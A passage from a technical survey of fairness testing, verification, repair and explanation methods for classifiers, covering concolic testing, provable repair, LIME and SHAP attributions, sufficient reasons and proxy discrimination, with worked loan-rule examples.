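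Newer tools make the distribution easier to state, but the guarantee still depends on it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, including prompts that differ only in a demographic group. The prompts must be drawn independently from the same distribution, so a tester can't use prompts found by a guided search. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates bounds that are certain for a single prompt, but it still has to sample when the claim covers many prompts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), on models that grade other models' answers, limits its certificate to a fixed batch of comparisons and a chosen way of altering them.

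Chaudhary and colleagues argue in *Lumos* that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for language models in real use, because some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts. This argument is plausible for a chatbot that accepts any text, but weaker for a lender's classifier with six input features, for which Kim and colleagues' verifier checked the whole input space in under two minutes.

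## Testing and proof applied to the same networks

The 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan collected have become a shared benchmark, so researchers can compare sampling, search and proof on the same models. Huang, Hong and Yu did this in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*. Their search uses concolic execution, a technique from ordinary software testing.

### Concolic execution

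"Concolic" is a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic". A concolic tester runs a program on an actual input and records, as formulas, the conditions that determined which branches the program took. It then reverses one of these conditions and uses an SMT solver to find an input that satisfies the new set of conditions. That input sends the program down a different path, and the tester repeats the process.

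In a ReLU network, every neuron is a branch because it is either on or off. The one-neuron loan network from earlier shows how this works:

score = income − 50 + ReLU(income + 10s − 52).

Suppose the tester starts with an income of 47 and sex s = 0. The neuron is off, the score is −3, and the network refuses. The neuron was off because 47 + 10s ≤ 52, so the tester keeps the income fixed and uses a solver to find a value of s with 47 + 10s > 52. The solver returns s = 1. The score is now 2 and the network approves, so the two inputs, which differ only in sex, are a discriminatory pair.

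PyCT, the tool that does this, examines one starting input at a time. From an income of 30 it would find nothing, because neither sex switches the neuron on. Huang and colleagues therefore built PyFair, which runs PyCT on two joined copies of the network and lets the unprotected features vary too. From an income of 30, it could proceed as follows:

1. It runs the copies with sexes 0 and 1. Both neurons are off and both copies refuse.
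2. It asks for an input that switches on only the neuron for sex 1. The solver returns an income of 43, which both copies still refuse.
3. It keeps the same neurons on and off, but asks for approval in the copy for sex 1. The solver returns 46, which the copy for sex 0 refuses, so this is a pair.

Fairify gives the solver all the cases in a box at once, while PyFair gives it one path at a time and runs the network on each input the solver returns. PyFair can prove that no discriminatory pair exists only if it explores every possible path and its formulas describe the network and the valid inputs exactly.

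### What each method found

The main comparison used PyCT, not PyFair, with up to 1,500 starting inputs per network. The protected attribute was race for the census networks, age for the bank networks and sex for the credit networks. Huang and colleagues also estimated violation rates by drawing 100 records from the dataset, changing the protected attribute to a random value, and repeating this 100 times.

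| Networks | Sampled violation rate | PyCT | Fairify, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of various kinds | 0.45–2.48% | pair in each | pair in each |
| 4 census, 1 bank | 0.52–1.54% | pair in each | no pair found |
| 4 bank | 0% | pair in each | pair in each |
| 1 credit | 0% | no pair found | pair |
| 1 credit | 0% | no pair found | no pair found |

PyCT found pairs in 23 networks and Fairify in 19, but the tools had different time budgets. PyCT ran 30 processes in parallel, and three of its successes took longer than 30 minutes, including one that took ten hours. Counting Fairify's longer run with smaller boxes, described earlier, would raise Fairify's total to 22.

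Sampling did better than this comparison suggests. A sampled rate above zero means that sampling found violations. It found them in 19 of the 25 networks, as many as Fairify did, including all five where PyCT found a violation and Fairify did not. Together, sampling and Fairify found violations in 24 networks, and PyCT adds none to that total.

Sampling found no violations in four of the bank networks. By the formula for clean samples, 10,000 draws without a violation put the rate below about 0.03%. Yet PyCT found violating pairs in these networks after testing between 13 and 590 inputs, probably because sampling replaced each customer's age with a single random age, while the solver looked for any age that would change the decision. If only one age in 70 changes it, a random replacement misses that age 69 times out of 70. Themis avoids this problem because it tries every protected value.

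PyCT has a different weakness in that its results depend on the starting inputs. In the credit network where only Fairify found a pair, the solver rejected all 15,000 of PyCT's attempts to reach a new path by changing sex, and the pair was elsewhere in the input space. In the last credit network, neither tool found a pair for sex, although Kim and colleagues' verifier found one for age.

Huang and colleagues ran PyFair on 17 networks, varying two or three protected attributes at once, and found discriminatory pairs in 15. PyFair was often faster than PyCT, but it took more than 11 hours on one credit network where PyCT had found a pair in 34 seconds by changing only sex.

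### Certifying networks that ignore age

To see whether PyFair could complete a proof, Huang and colleagues set all the weights on age to zero in the five credit networks. PyFair proved two of them fair within the 30-minute limit, one in 40 seconds and the other in 29 minutes 58 seconds. It ran out of time on the other three. The two certified networks had about 20 branch conditions on the first run, compared with 102, 202 and 248 for the others.

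A program that checked the weights first could certify all five networks immediately, without a solver, because the two copies differ only in age and the zero weights remove that difference before it reaches any neuron. The experiment still tests PyFair, which explores the paths without using this shortcut. A network can also be fair in a way that can't be seen by inspecting its weights, and exploring every path in such a network seems practical only if it is very small.

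### Solving for violations on a stand-in

PyFair needs the network's weights. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, use a solver without them. Their method, verification-based testing, trains a second model to imitate the classifier and then looks for violations in the imitation, whose structure the tester knows. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to other properties in a tool called MLCheck. It works as follows:

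1. It runs the real classifier on a set of inputs and trains the stand-in on the decisions.
2. It asks a solver for a violation in the stand-in.
3. If the solver returns one, it runs the real classifier on the same inputs.
4. If the real classifier doesn't violate the property there, it adds those inputs to the training data, retrains the stand-in and tries again.

Suppose a stand-in for the loan rule has learned a cutoff of 44 for sex 1 and 51 for sex 0. The solver might return an income of 50, which the stand-in approves only for sex 1 but the real rule approves for both sexes. After this error is corrected, the stand-in might learn a cutoff of 50 for sex 0. The solver might then return 47, an income at which the real rule does treat the sexes differently.

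A pair confirmed on the real classifier proves that it discriminates, but a proof that the stand-in has no such pair doesn't show that the real classifier has none. If the training inputs include nobody with an income from 45 to 49, the stand-in may learn the same cutoff for both sexes. The solver would then correctly certify the stand-in even though the real rule discriminates. The method is therefore a way of testing the real classifier, with a verifier choosing the inputs, and can't certify it. Sharma and Wehrheim report that it was more effective than existing fairness testing techniques on several benchmark models.

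### Discrimination clusters

In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues present HyFair, a tool that combines a solver with random search to find the most severe violations. Like DICE, HyFair runs one set of unprotected features with every protected value and groups the resulting scores. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 20 bands and counts how many contain a score. For example, if a network gives a loan applicant scores in ten different bands depending on age, the applicant's features produce ten clusters.

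HyFair first uses a mixed-integer linear program to look for the largest possible gap between the scores of two matching inputs:

largest gap = max |N(x, s) − N(x, s′)|.

If this gap is at most 0.05, HyFair certifies the network. Otherwise, it starts a random search from the solver's pair and looks for the input with the most clusters.

Akash and colleagues tested HyFair on 20 of the 25 networks, and its solver found more violations than Fairify on 17 of them. In one census network, the four-hour search found an average of 2,245 violations, of which about four reached the maximum of 19 clusters. A developer who can't investigate thousands of violations could start with those few.

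The certificate is less useful because a small gap between scores doesn't rule out a discriminatory pair. If the threshold is 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to different decisions even though they are only 0.02 apart. Conversely, scores of 0.1 and 0.3 exceed the permitted gap even though both lead to refusal.

The reported certificates are also doubtful. Akash and colleagues count two bank networks as certified because their solver found no violation in either, but in their own comparison Fairify found violations in both. In one of the networks, the scores fell into about five bands, so they must span more than 0.15, three times the permitted gap. The solver had a limit of 100 seconds and may have run out of time, which would make the result undecided. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on the time limit and the starting input.

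### Retraining on the pairs

Developers often retrain a network on the violations a testing tool finds. The method used with ADF and EIDIG takes a random 5% of the discriminatory inputs found, labels them by majority vote and adds them to the training data. Huang and colleagues examined a network trained on census data before and after such retraining, with race, age and sex as the protected attributes.

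| Network | Sampled violation rate | Time PyFair took to find a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.33% | 8.5 hours |
| Retrained with ADF | 2.61% | 6.8 hours |
| Retrained with EIDIG, gradients updated every five steps | 1.00% | 4.4 hours |
| Retrained with EIDIG, gradients not updated | 1.24% | 6.1 hours |

PyFair found a violating pair in every retrained network, but that adds little, because a sampled rate of 1.00% already means about 100 violations in 10,000 draws. The 72% to 89% reduction in the sampled rate after retraining is more informative, though it still leaves many people exposed to discrimination.

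Retraining can also make the worst cases worse. When Akash and colleagues retrained one bank network on violations that HyFair had found, the share of search inputs that were violations fell from 16.0% to 2.6%, but the largest number of clusters rose from six to nine. In one census network, the share of violations rose from 57% to 81%. These shares come from a guided search, so they aren't violation rates, but they show that retraining doesn't reliably remove the violations the search can find.

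### Provable repair

The repair method of Ma and colleagues gives a proof for a chosen set of people and everyone who counts as similar to them. In their tests, the chosen set consists of 100 random training records. Their tool, ProF, has two stages:

1. It calculates bounds on the last hidden layer for each person and everyone similar, then adjusts the earlier layers to narrow those bounds. It uses up to 500 training records to preserve accuracy.
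2. It changes the final layer as little as possible, subject to the condition that each person and everyone similar get the same decision.

In its second stage, ProF solves a mixed-integer linear program. Each person's lowest possible score must be at least zero, or their highest possible score must be below zero.

More precise bounds let the repair change the network less. In the earlier example with two neurons, the score is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the neurons' outputs. The lowest true score is −0.6, so the network refuses some people and approves others who count as similar. Simple intervals bound each output at 14, for a total of 28. To guarantee approval for everyone, the repair would have to shrink both weights from 0.1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. ProF accounts for the fact that x₂ raises one output as it lowers the other. Its bounds limit the total to 19.6, so weights of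 0.051 are enough. The true maximum is 16, so even this repair changes the weights more than necessary.

The table shows averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. A repair took 18 seconds on average.

| Measure | Before repair | After repair | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among the 100 chosen people | 9.2% | 0% | proof |
| Violations in the full dataset | 10.6% | 0.43% | measurement |
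| Violations among 100,000 random inputs | 4.8% | 0.33% | measurement |
| Accuracy on test data | 79.1% | 76.9% | measurement |

Four tools, including ADF and EIDIG, searched for discriminatory inputs beyond the people covered by the proof. On average, they found 84% to 95% fewer after the repair than before it, but they still found some in 10 of the 16 settings tested.

They found no such pairs in the repaired credit networks, but this may not mean the repair succeeded. The networks repaired for sex and for age both classified 69.67% of the test cases correctly, about the same as approving everyone, and a network that approved everyone would have no such pairs. Counting the networks' refusals would show whether this is what happened. The census results are more convincing because the repaired networks were still 82% to 84% accurate, well above the 75% for a constant prediction.

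*Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* describes a tool, FaVeR, that repairs a network using counterexamples from its own verifier. Repair lowered accuracy by about one to two percentage points on bank, credit and census networks. The repaired credit network was 69.3% accurate.

### Certified training

Zhang and Sun aim for a guarantee over the whole input space. Once Fairify has certified their untrained network, they randomize the protected attribute during training. If the attribute has m possible values, the method keeps a person's true value with probability

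e^γ ÷ (e^γ + m − 1),

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other values at random. With two sexes and γ = 0, this is a coin toss. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the effects of the different protected values on the weights cancel out on average.

Even if the average update is zero, a particular update may not be. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight v on sex, coded as −1 or 1, and v starts at zero. Each training record pushes v up or down depending on the coin toss. In a batch of 64 records with equally strong pushes, the pushes cancel exactly only about 10% of the time. After any other batch, v is no longer zero, and changing sex can flip the decision for an applicant close enough to the threshold.

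Zhang and Sun's theorem states only that an updated network is "expected" to be fair, and they bound the probability that an update deviates by more than a chosen amount. They then describe the trained network as guaranteed to be fair, a stronger claim than the theorem supports. A developer who needs a certificate would still have to verify the network after training.

In the tests, however, changing the protected attribute never changed the decision for anyone, across nine combinations of dataset and attribute. Accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower on average than with ordinary training, and the largest loss was 4.8 points, on the reoffending data. In a network that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, changing the student's sex changed the decision for 74% of the test set after ordinary training. Zhang and Sun's method reduced this to zero with almost no loss of accuracy.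 For the census data, finding no violations among 6,512 people means that the violation rate in the same population is below about 0.05%, at 95% confidence.

A simple alternative to both provable repair and certified training is to retrain the network without the protected attribute. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Zhang and Sun compare their methods with this option, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the more complicated methods are worth using for the narrow property.

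Repair has a clearer advantage when the owner can't retrain the network, or when the property also covers small differences in other features. Removing the protected attribute doesn't stop a network from treating two people differently because one works an hour more per week. In six tests of these broader properties, Ma and colleagues again proved that no violations remained for the 100 chosen people. The average violation rate in the full datasets fell from 6.7% to 0.5%.

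## What explanations add to testing and to proof

A discriminatory pair shows that a protected attribute changed a decision, but not how the classifier weighed the applicant's other features. Developers and auditors often use explanations to find that out. An explanation, usually computed after training, describes why a classifier made a particular decision. According to Vidal and Ferry, it may also show how the decision could have been different or which features influenced it most.

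### LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

Feature attribution assigns each feature a number for its contribution to one decision. LIME, a popular method, gets these numbers from a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input. As *LimeOut* (2020) outlines it, LIME works as follows:

1. It generates inputs around the original one and runs the classifier on them.
2. It weights these inputs, with higher weights for those closer to the original.
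3. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier's answers on the weighted inputs.
4. It reports the features with the largest coefficients in that model.

The result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance, which determines the size of the neighborhood.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. It starts from the average decision, reveals the person's features one at a time and records how the average changes. The order matters, so SHAP averages over all orders. The loan rule has two features and therefore two orders, and the contribution of sex is

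½ × [v(sex) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(income and sex) − v(income)],

where v is the approval rate among inputs with the revealed values. For an applicant of sex 1 with an income of 47, that is ½ × (55% − 52.5%) + ½ × (100% − 50%), or 26.25 points.

| Applicant of sex 1 | Average approval rate | Contribution of income | Contribution of sex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 47 | 52.5 | +21.25 | +26.25 | 100 (approved) |
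| Income 80 | 52.5 | +46.25 | +1.25 | 100 (approved) |

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would change the decision. For an applicant of sex 0 with an income of 47, either raising the income to 50 or changing the sex to 1 would do so. If the change involves only protected attributes, the original and changed inputs form a discriminatory pair, which is what a fairness tester looks for.

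### Explanations that steer a search

Concolic testing reverses the conditions that sent an input down a particular path through the program. A tester who can only query the classifier can't see those conditions. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, take approximate conditions from an explanation instead. (The work appeared the following year as *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019).) Their method works as follows:

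1. It takes a record from the training data and runs the classifier on it with every combination of protected values.
2. It uses LIME to build a small decision tree that imitates the classifier near that record. The record's path through the tree is a list of conditions, each with a confidence score.
3. If the record is a violation, the method reverses one low-confidence condition on an unprotected feature and keeps the rest. Such a small change is likely to preserve the discrimination.
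4. It also reverses high-confidence conditions, to reach regions where the classifier behaves differently, but gives the resulting inputs the lowest priority.
5. A solver finds an input that satisfies each new list of conditions, and the process repeats from there.

Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with Themis on 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using logistic regression and up to 1,000 tests for each. On average, 30.3% of their tests found discrimination, compared with 6.4% for Themis. Of the 3,638 violations, 3,575 came from step 3 and only four from step 4. The explanations were therefore useful mainly for finding more violations near a known one, and Aequitas does this without explanations. On a fraud dataset, the method never found a first violation, although random sampling found three.

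ExpGA, which Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, developed, uses explanations to choose starting points. It needs the classifier's scores but not its weights:

1. It explains the classifier's decisions on training records and ranks the features by importance. A record becomes a starting point if the protected attribute ranks high enough.
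2. It measures how much the classifier's score for each record changes with the protected attribute. Records with larger changes are more likely to survive to the next round.
3. It swaps groups of feature values between surviving records and randomly changes about 5% of the unprotected values.
4. It changes the protected attribute in each new record, saves the record if the decision flips, and returns to step 2.

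The next table shows how many discriminatory inputs each tool found in an hour on neural networks, with the share of tests that were hits in brackets.

| Data and attribute | Aequitas | Agarwal and colleagues | ADF | ExpGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, sex | 1,797 (2%) | 871 (12%) | 24,974 (22%) | 141,049 (29%) |
| Census, race | 551 (2%) | 588 (14%) | 8,097 (17%) | 30,171 (33%) |
| Census, age | 1,107 (9%) | 1,530 (37%) | 21,795 (54%) | 29,467 (68%) |
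| German credit, sex | 1,596 (4%) | 1,321 (17%) | 8,052 (13%) | 65,009 (23%) |
| German credit, age | 5,146 (44%) | 4,659 (61%) | 5,957 (28%) | 34,048 (73%) |
| Bank marketing, age | 2,915 (20%) | 2,592 (69%) | 11,852 (43%) | 27,099 (58%) |

Explanations probably account for only part of the success. When Fan and colleagues kept the starting points but replaced the genetic algorithm with random exploration, the share of hits fell to 6% or less. They also used a loose ranking requirement, set so that about a fifth of the records would qualify. On the German credit data, rank 14 out of 20 features was high enough.

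ExpGA also works on text, where it swaps words such as "actor" and "actress". On film reviews, between 1.5% and 5.6% of its tests found discrimination. This share is lower than for tabular data, partly because the tool can replace words only with close synonyms to keep sentences readable.

A poor explanation can waste tests but does little other harm in either method, because both tools run the real classifier on every input before they report a violation.

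### Explanations as evidence of bias

Much more depends on an explanation's accuracy when an auditor treats it as evidence. If the explanation gives the protected attribute no weight, the auditor may too readily conclude that the attribute had no effect on the decision and that the classifier therefore doesn't discriminate.

If LIME explains the loan rule's decision for an applicant with an income of 80 by drawing inputs with incomes between 70 and 90, the rule approves all of them, and the fitted model gives sex a weight of zero. That weight is correct for this applicant, but the rule discriminates by sex at incomes from 45 to 49. Explaining more applicants would help, but this is again random sampling, so finding no discrimination would have the same limits as evidence that the rule is fair.

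A zero weight can even be wrong about the applicant. Suppose LIME gives equal weight to every input in a neighborhood, and each income occurs equally often with both sexes. The linear model's coefficient for sex is then

A − B,

where A is the share of incomes in the neighborhood at which the rule favors sex 1 and B the share at which it favors sex 0. The altered loan rule from the first section favors sex 1 from 45 to 49 and sex 0 from 50 to 54. In a neighborhood from 45 to 54, the coefficient is 50% − 50% = 0, although sex determines the decision for every applicant in it. This is the cancellation that affects the group score, on a smaller scale.

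SHAP has the opposite problem in the table above. At an income of 80, it attributes 1.25 points to sex, although changing the applicant's sex wouldn't change the decision. The 1.25 points come from the slightly higher approval rate for sex 1 across the whole input space. They correctly show that sex affects some of the rule's decisions, but a reader could mistake them for evidence of discrimination in this one.

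The size of an attribution is a poor substitute for changing the attribute and running the classifier again. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that attribution size failed to identify the hiring decisions that had changed. Its audit tool detects bias by altering features that may stand in for protected ones and checking whether the decision changes. The tool still uses attributions to name the responsible features.

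Under the postcode rule, LIME gives ethnicity no weight for anyone, so an auditor who looks only at that weight would miss the 60-point gap between the groups' approval rates.

SHAP's attributions for this rule depend on how it fills in missing features. Suppose the two groups are equally large, so the overall approval rate is 50%, and an applicant from group 1 lives in North. One version of SHAP draws the missing postcode without regard to ethnicity, so revealing the applicant's ethnicity changes nothing and postcode gets all 50 points. Another version draws the postcode from the applicant's own group, 80% of whom live in North, so ethnicity gets ½ × (80 − 50) = 15 points and postcode gets 35.

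The version that gives ethnicity no points describes what the classifier uses, while the version that gives it 15 points also reflects what ethnicity predicts. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the field, warns that when SHAP splits credit between a protected attribute and its proxies, the result can be technically correct but misleading about the source of discrimination. The review also warns that LIME may test the classifier on inputs far from any in the training data.

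Correlated features can also make attributions unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, for certain pairs of correlated features, two independent SHAP audits will disagree half the time about whether a model relies on a proxy. In one example, a lender trains the same kind of model twice with different random seeds. SHAP ranks income highest in one model and debt-to-income ratio highest in the other, so the same applicant would receive a different reason for refusal from each. The paper proposes training many models and combining their attributions. The instability is a serious problem for claims about a lender's training method or data. It matters less for an audit of one classifier already in use, because two differently trained models may really rely on different features.

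SHAP's results can also change with how the data represent a feature, as *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) discusses. These errors are accidental, but a developer can deliberately build a classifier whose explanations hide its dependence on a protected attribute.

Explanations also affect how people judge decisions. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they received clear, individual reasons for it, whether a human or a machine had decided. But clear reasons can accompany unfair decisions. The lender in the loan example could write to a refused applicant of sex 0 with an income of 47, "We would have approved you if your income had been 50." That explanation is true, specific and useful, but it omits that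 an applicant of sex 1 needed only 45.

There is some evidence that explanations about fairness itself improve human decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied parole decisions made with AI advice and found a slightly positive effect. The explanations were meant to expose racial bias in the advice, but participants' decisions typically still differed more by race than by sex.

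Researchers who use attributions for audits can answer some of these criticisms well by comparing the attributions of whole groups instead of looking for a zero attribution in one explanation. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describe the Equal Treatment Inspector, a tool that computes SHAP values for many people and tests whether the values have the same distribution in each protected group.

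This test relies on the fact that a person's SHAP values and the average score add up to that person's score. If the SHAP values have the same joint distribution in both groups, the scores also have the same distribution, so the approval rates must be equal, which is demographic parity. The reverse isn't true, because a classifier could approve two groups at the same rate for different reasons.

For the postcode rule, the version of SHAP that ignores correlations gives postcode +50 points for applicants from North and −50 for those from South. In group 1, 80% of applicants get +50, compared with 20% in group 0, so the test would find the disparity. Comparing approval rates would find it too, but the attributions also identify postcode as responsible. Like other results about group fairness, the guarantee depends on the population, and a test on a sample can be wrong.

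### Sufficient reasons

LIME and SHAP summarize a classifier's behavior with numbers, whereas a logical explanation is a claim that someone can prove. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of a person's feature values that fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. "Minimal" means no value can be left out.

A simple way to find a sufficient reason is to start with all of the person's feature values and use a solver to check them one by one. A value is dropped unless dropping it would allow a different decision for some input. One decision can have several sufficient reasons, and the order of the checks determines which one this method finds.

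Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, which means that the input belongs to a discriminatory pair. They call a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. They then prove two tests:

- A decision is biased if and only if every sufficient reason for it includes a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that includes a protected feature.

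Their theory covers yes-or-no features. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) extends the computation of reasons to numeric features in decision trees. For the loan rule, two yes-or-no features are enough to represent income: whether it is at least 45 and whether it is at least 50.

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Is the decision biased? | Do the reasons prove that the rule is biased? |
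|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 47, sex 1 | approved | "at least 45 and sex 1" | yes | yes |
| Income 47, sex 0 | refused | "below 50 and sex 0" | yes | yes |
| Income 80, sex 1 | approved | "at least 50"; "at least 45 and sex 1" | no | yes |
| Income 80, sex 0 | approved | "at least 50" | no | no |

In the third row, LIME correctly gave sex no weight at an income of 80, because sex has no effect on that decision. But one of the two sufficient reasons includes sex, which proves that the rule discriminates against someone else. If sex never mattered, "at least 45" would be enough on its own, and the reason that includes sex wouldn't be minimal.

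The fourth row shows that even if one applicant's reasons don't mention sex, the rule may still use sex for other applicants. The wording of the reasons also matters. If a reason had to state the exact income, the only sufficient reason at an income of 80 would be "income is 80" for either sex, which would not reveal the discrimination at lower incomes.

For a single decision, the first test is more work than necessary, because an auditor can run the classifier with every protected value instead. Sufficient reasons are more useful because they cover many inputs at once. "At least 50" proves that all 100 inputs with such an income receive the same decision. The second test can also expose discrimination that doesn't affect the person in question.

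Explaining the decisions of large classifiers takes a lot of computation. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes that a decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth avoid listing them by converting the classifier into a special kind of logical circuit. Computing a formula that summarizes all the reasons then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. But no known conversion is quick for every classifier, because such a conversion would also quickly solve the subset-sum problem, which scorecards can encode.

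### Reasons that cover only one group

The tests don't detect proxies. In the postcode rule, the only sufficient reason for approval is "lives in North". That reason doesn't include ethnicity, so both tests find no bias.

In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) extend the definition to also count a reason as biased if all the real people it covers have the same protected value. In their example from the German credit data, the sufficient reason for rating one man a good risk includes being single and wanting a loan for a car. No woman in the data meets both conditions, so the reason covers only men.

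This definition is a strict logical rule, so it can't express the idea that a feature is a strong but imperfect proxy. It would catch the postcode rule if everyone in North belonged to group 1, but 20% of group 0 live there, so the reason covers people of both groups and passes. In the credit example, the reason would pass if even one woman had applied for a car loan.

Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, examine how the domain constraints that testers add to exclude impossible people can also exclude evidence of discrimination. Suppose only women can take a three-month parental leave, and a company refuses all women a bonus. A woman who has taken this leave has no valid male counterpart, so testers cannot use a discriminatory pair to show that the decision about her was unfair.

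Another of their examples is a rule for working from home that doesn't use the employee's sex. The company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, unless they work part-time and took leave both before and after the birth. Mothers must take both kinds of leave, while part-time fathers are allowed only one. The rule therefore refuses every part-time mother and approves every part-time father who took leave. Changing the sex field never changes the decision, so the rule has no discriminatory pair.

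Cooper and Bousdira detect the problem by keeping only the most general explanations among valid inputs. For a part-time mother, "part-time, with leave before and after the birth" is enough to determine the decision, and so is "part-time and female". Only women can meet the first description, so the second covers everyone the first does and more. The first is therefore discarded, and the only explanation left includes a protected feature, so the decision counts as unfair.

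They prove that if no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones, this stricter property is equivalent to having no valid discriminatory pair. When such constraints exist, the explanation-based check can find unfairness that comparing pairs would miss. The check also appears to be much harder to compute. A standard logic solver can search for valid pairs, while the best known upper bounds for the explanation-based properties are in higher complexity classes.

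### Explanations of a guarantee

An explanation can also describe whom a guarantee covers. Calzavara and colleagues do this with readable conditions. An applicant can check whether a condition applies to them without seeing the classifier, and the condition's truth doesn't depend on an approximation like the one LIME uses.

A guarantee of equal treatment requires less than a sufficient reason does. A sufficient reason covers only people who all get the same decision, but the guarantee can cover both approvals and refusals, as long as the protected attribute doesn't affect any of them.

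Explanations can also describe where discrimination occurs, as in the rules of *Fairness Invariants* and the account of discrimination clusters in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*.

### Decisions that depend on a few training labels

All the explanations so far take the trained classifier as given. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, ask whether a few different labels in the training data would have led to a different decision. For example, if past loan officers wrongly recorded some women as bad risks, a network could learn from those labels and refuse another woman a loan, even if changing her sex in the input would not change the decision.

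They call a changed training set that reverses the decision a counterfactual dataset. Trying every possible set isn't feasible, since there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels out of 10,000. Their method therefore ranks the labels first:

1. It approximates the network by linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ zᵢyᵢ. Labels with a large |zᵢ| have the most influence.
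2. It calculates how similar each training example is to the person concerned, by comparing which neurons are on and off.
3. It combines the two rankings, flips the label at the top, retrains the network and checks the decision.
4. If the decision is unchanged, it tries other labels, up to a limit.

On the German credit data, flipping one label was enough to reverse the decision for 38 of the 182 people tested. The method found a suitable label for all 38, while random selection found one for 17. On four larger datasets, the method reversed the decision for 9% to 22% of the people tested by flipping at most 0.1% of the labels. The true shares may be higher, because the method doesn't try every combination.

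These results show that some decisions are fragile, but they don't show that the flipped labels were biased. Flipping a single label could reverse a borderline decision even if every label in the data were correct. Users can restrict the search to labels they suspect of bias, but Kim, Mitchell and Wang acknowledge that choosing realistic restrictions takes expertise from the social sciences. A counterfactual dataset is therefore best used to identify training records for a person to investigate.

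## From a passed check to the claim that a classifier is fair

Suppose a bank gets a certificate that its classifier has no discriminatory pair, and announces that the classifier is fair. The certificate is about a mathematical model, while the announcement is about how the bank treats people. To get from one to the other, the bank needs three premises:

1. The property captures the wrong that people object to.
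2. The check covers the right inputs.
3. The model that the verifier analyzed is the system that the bank uses.

A bank that relies on testing needs versions of the same premises, although testing the live system avoids part of the third.

### A property that is too easy to satisfy

The postcode rule is a counterexample to premise one. It approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, although changing the ethnicity field never changes the output. If the bank deletes that field, the no-pair property holds automatically and the approval rates stay the same. Any bank can get a certificate this way, however much the other features reveal about the protected attribute.

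A classifier can also violate the property without wronging anyone. The World Health Organization's cutoff for anemia is 13 grams of hemoglobin per deciliter of blood for men and 12 for women who are not pregnant. A classifier that applies these cutoffs gives different diagnoses to a man and a woman who both have 12.5 grams, which makes them a discriminatory pair. But a single cutoff would misdiagnose some men or some women.

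Testing needs premise one just as much, because a pair that a tester finds could be as harmless as this one.

One reply is that someone else should choose the property. Segal and colleagues take this position, and design their test for whichever group definition people have already accepted. This division of labor is sensible if somebody does choose the property carefully. But in *Software Fairness*, Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022) surveyed 164 publications and found that researchers had largely neglected how to specify fairness requirements.

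### Changing sex or race with all else held fixed

A discriminatory pair compares two people who differ only in sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that this kind of comparison rests on a misunderstanding of what sex is. The paper mainly criticizes causal diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what, but it also argues that most interpretations of experiments with matched applicants make the same mistake.

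In the 1970s, for example, Berkeley accepted 44% of male graduate applicants and 35% of female graduate applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants per place. A causal diagram of this case has one arrow directly from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst imagines that everyone applies to the math department and then changes only the sex on the form.

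This calculation assumes modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one causal link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this holds for sex. They see the fact that more men than women apply to study math as part of what sex is as a social category, not as an effect of some separate trait called sex.

They compare sex to being Catholic. Nobody could separate the effect of Catholicism from the effects of the Pope, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection, because these help make the religion what it is. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics replaced it with a Saturday service at a synagogue, the meaning of "Catholic" would change.

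Their contrasting case is an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but this isn't discrimination in the morally serious sense, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. They would have one if schools and parents started steering children with attached earlobes away from math. On this account, discriminating by sex means acting on such social meanings, so the distinction between direct and indirect effects matters much less morally.

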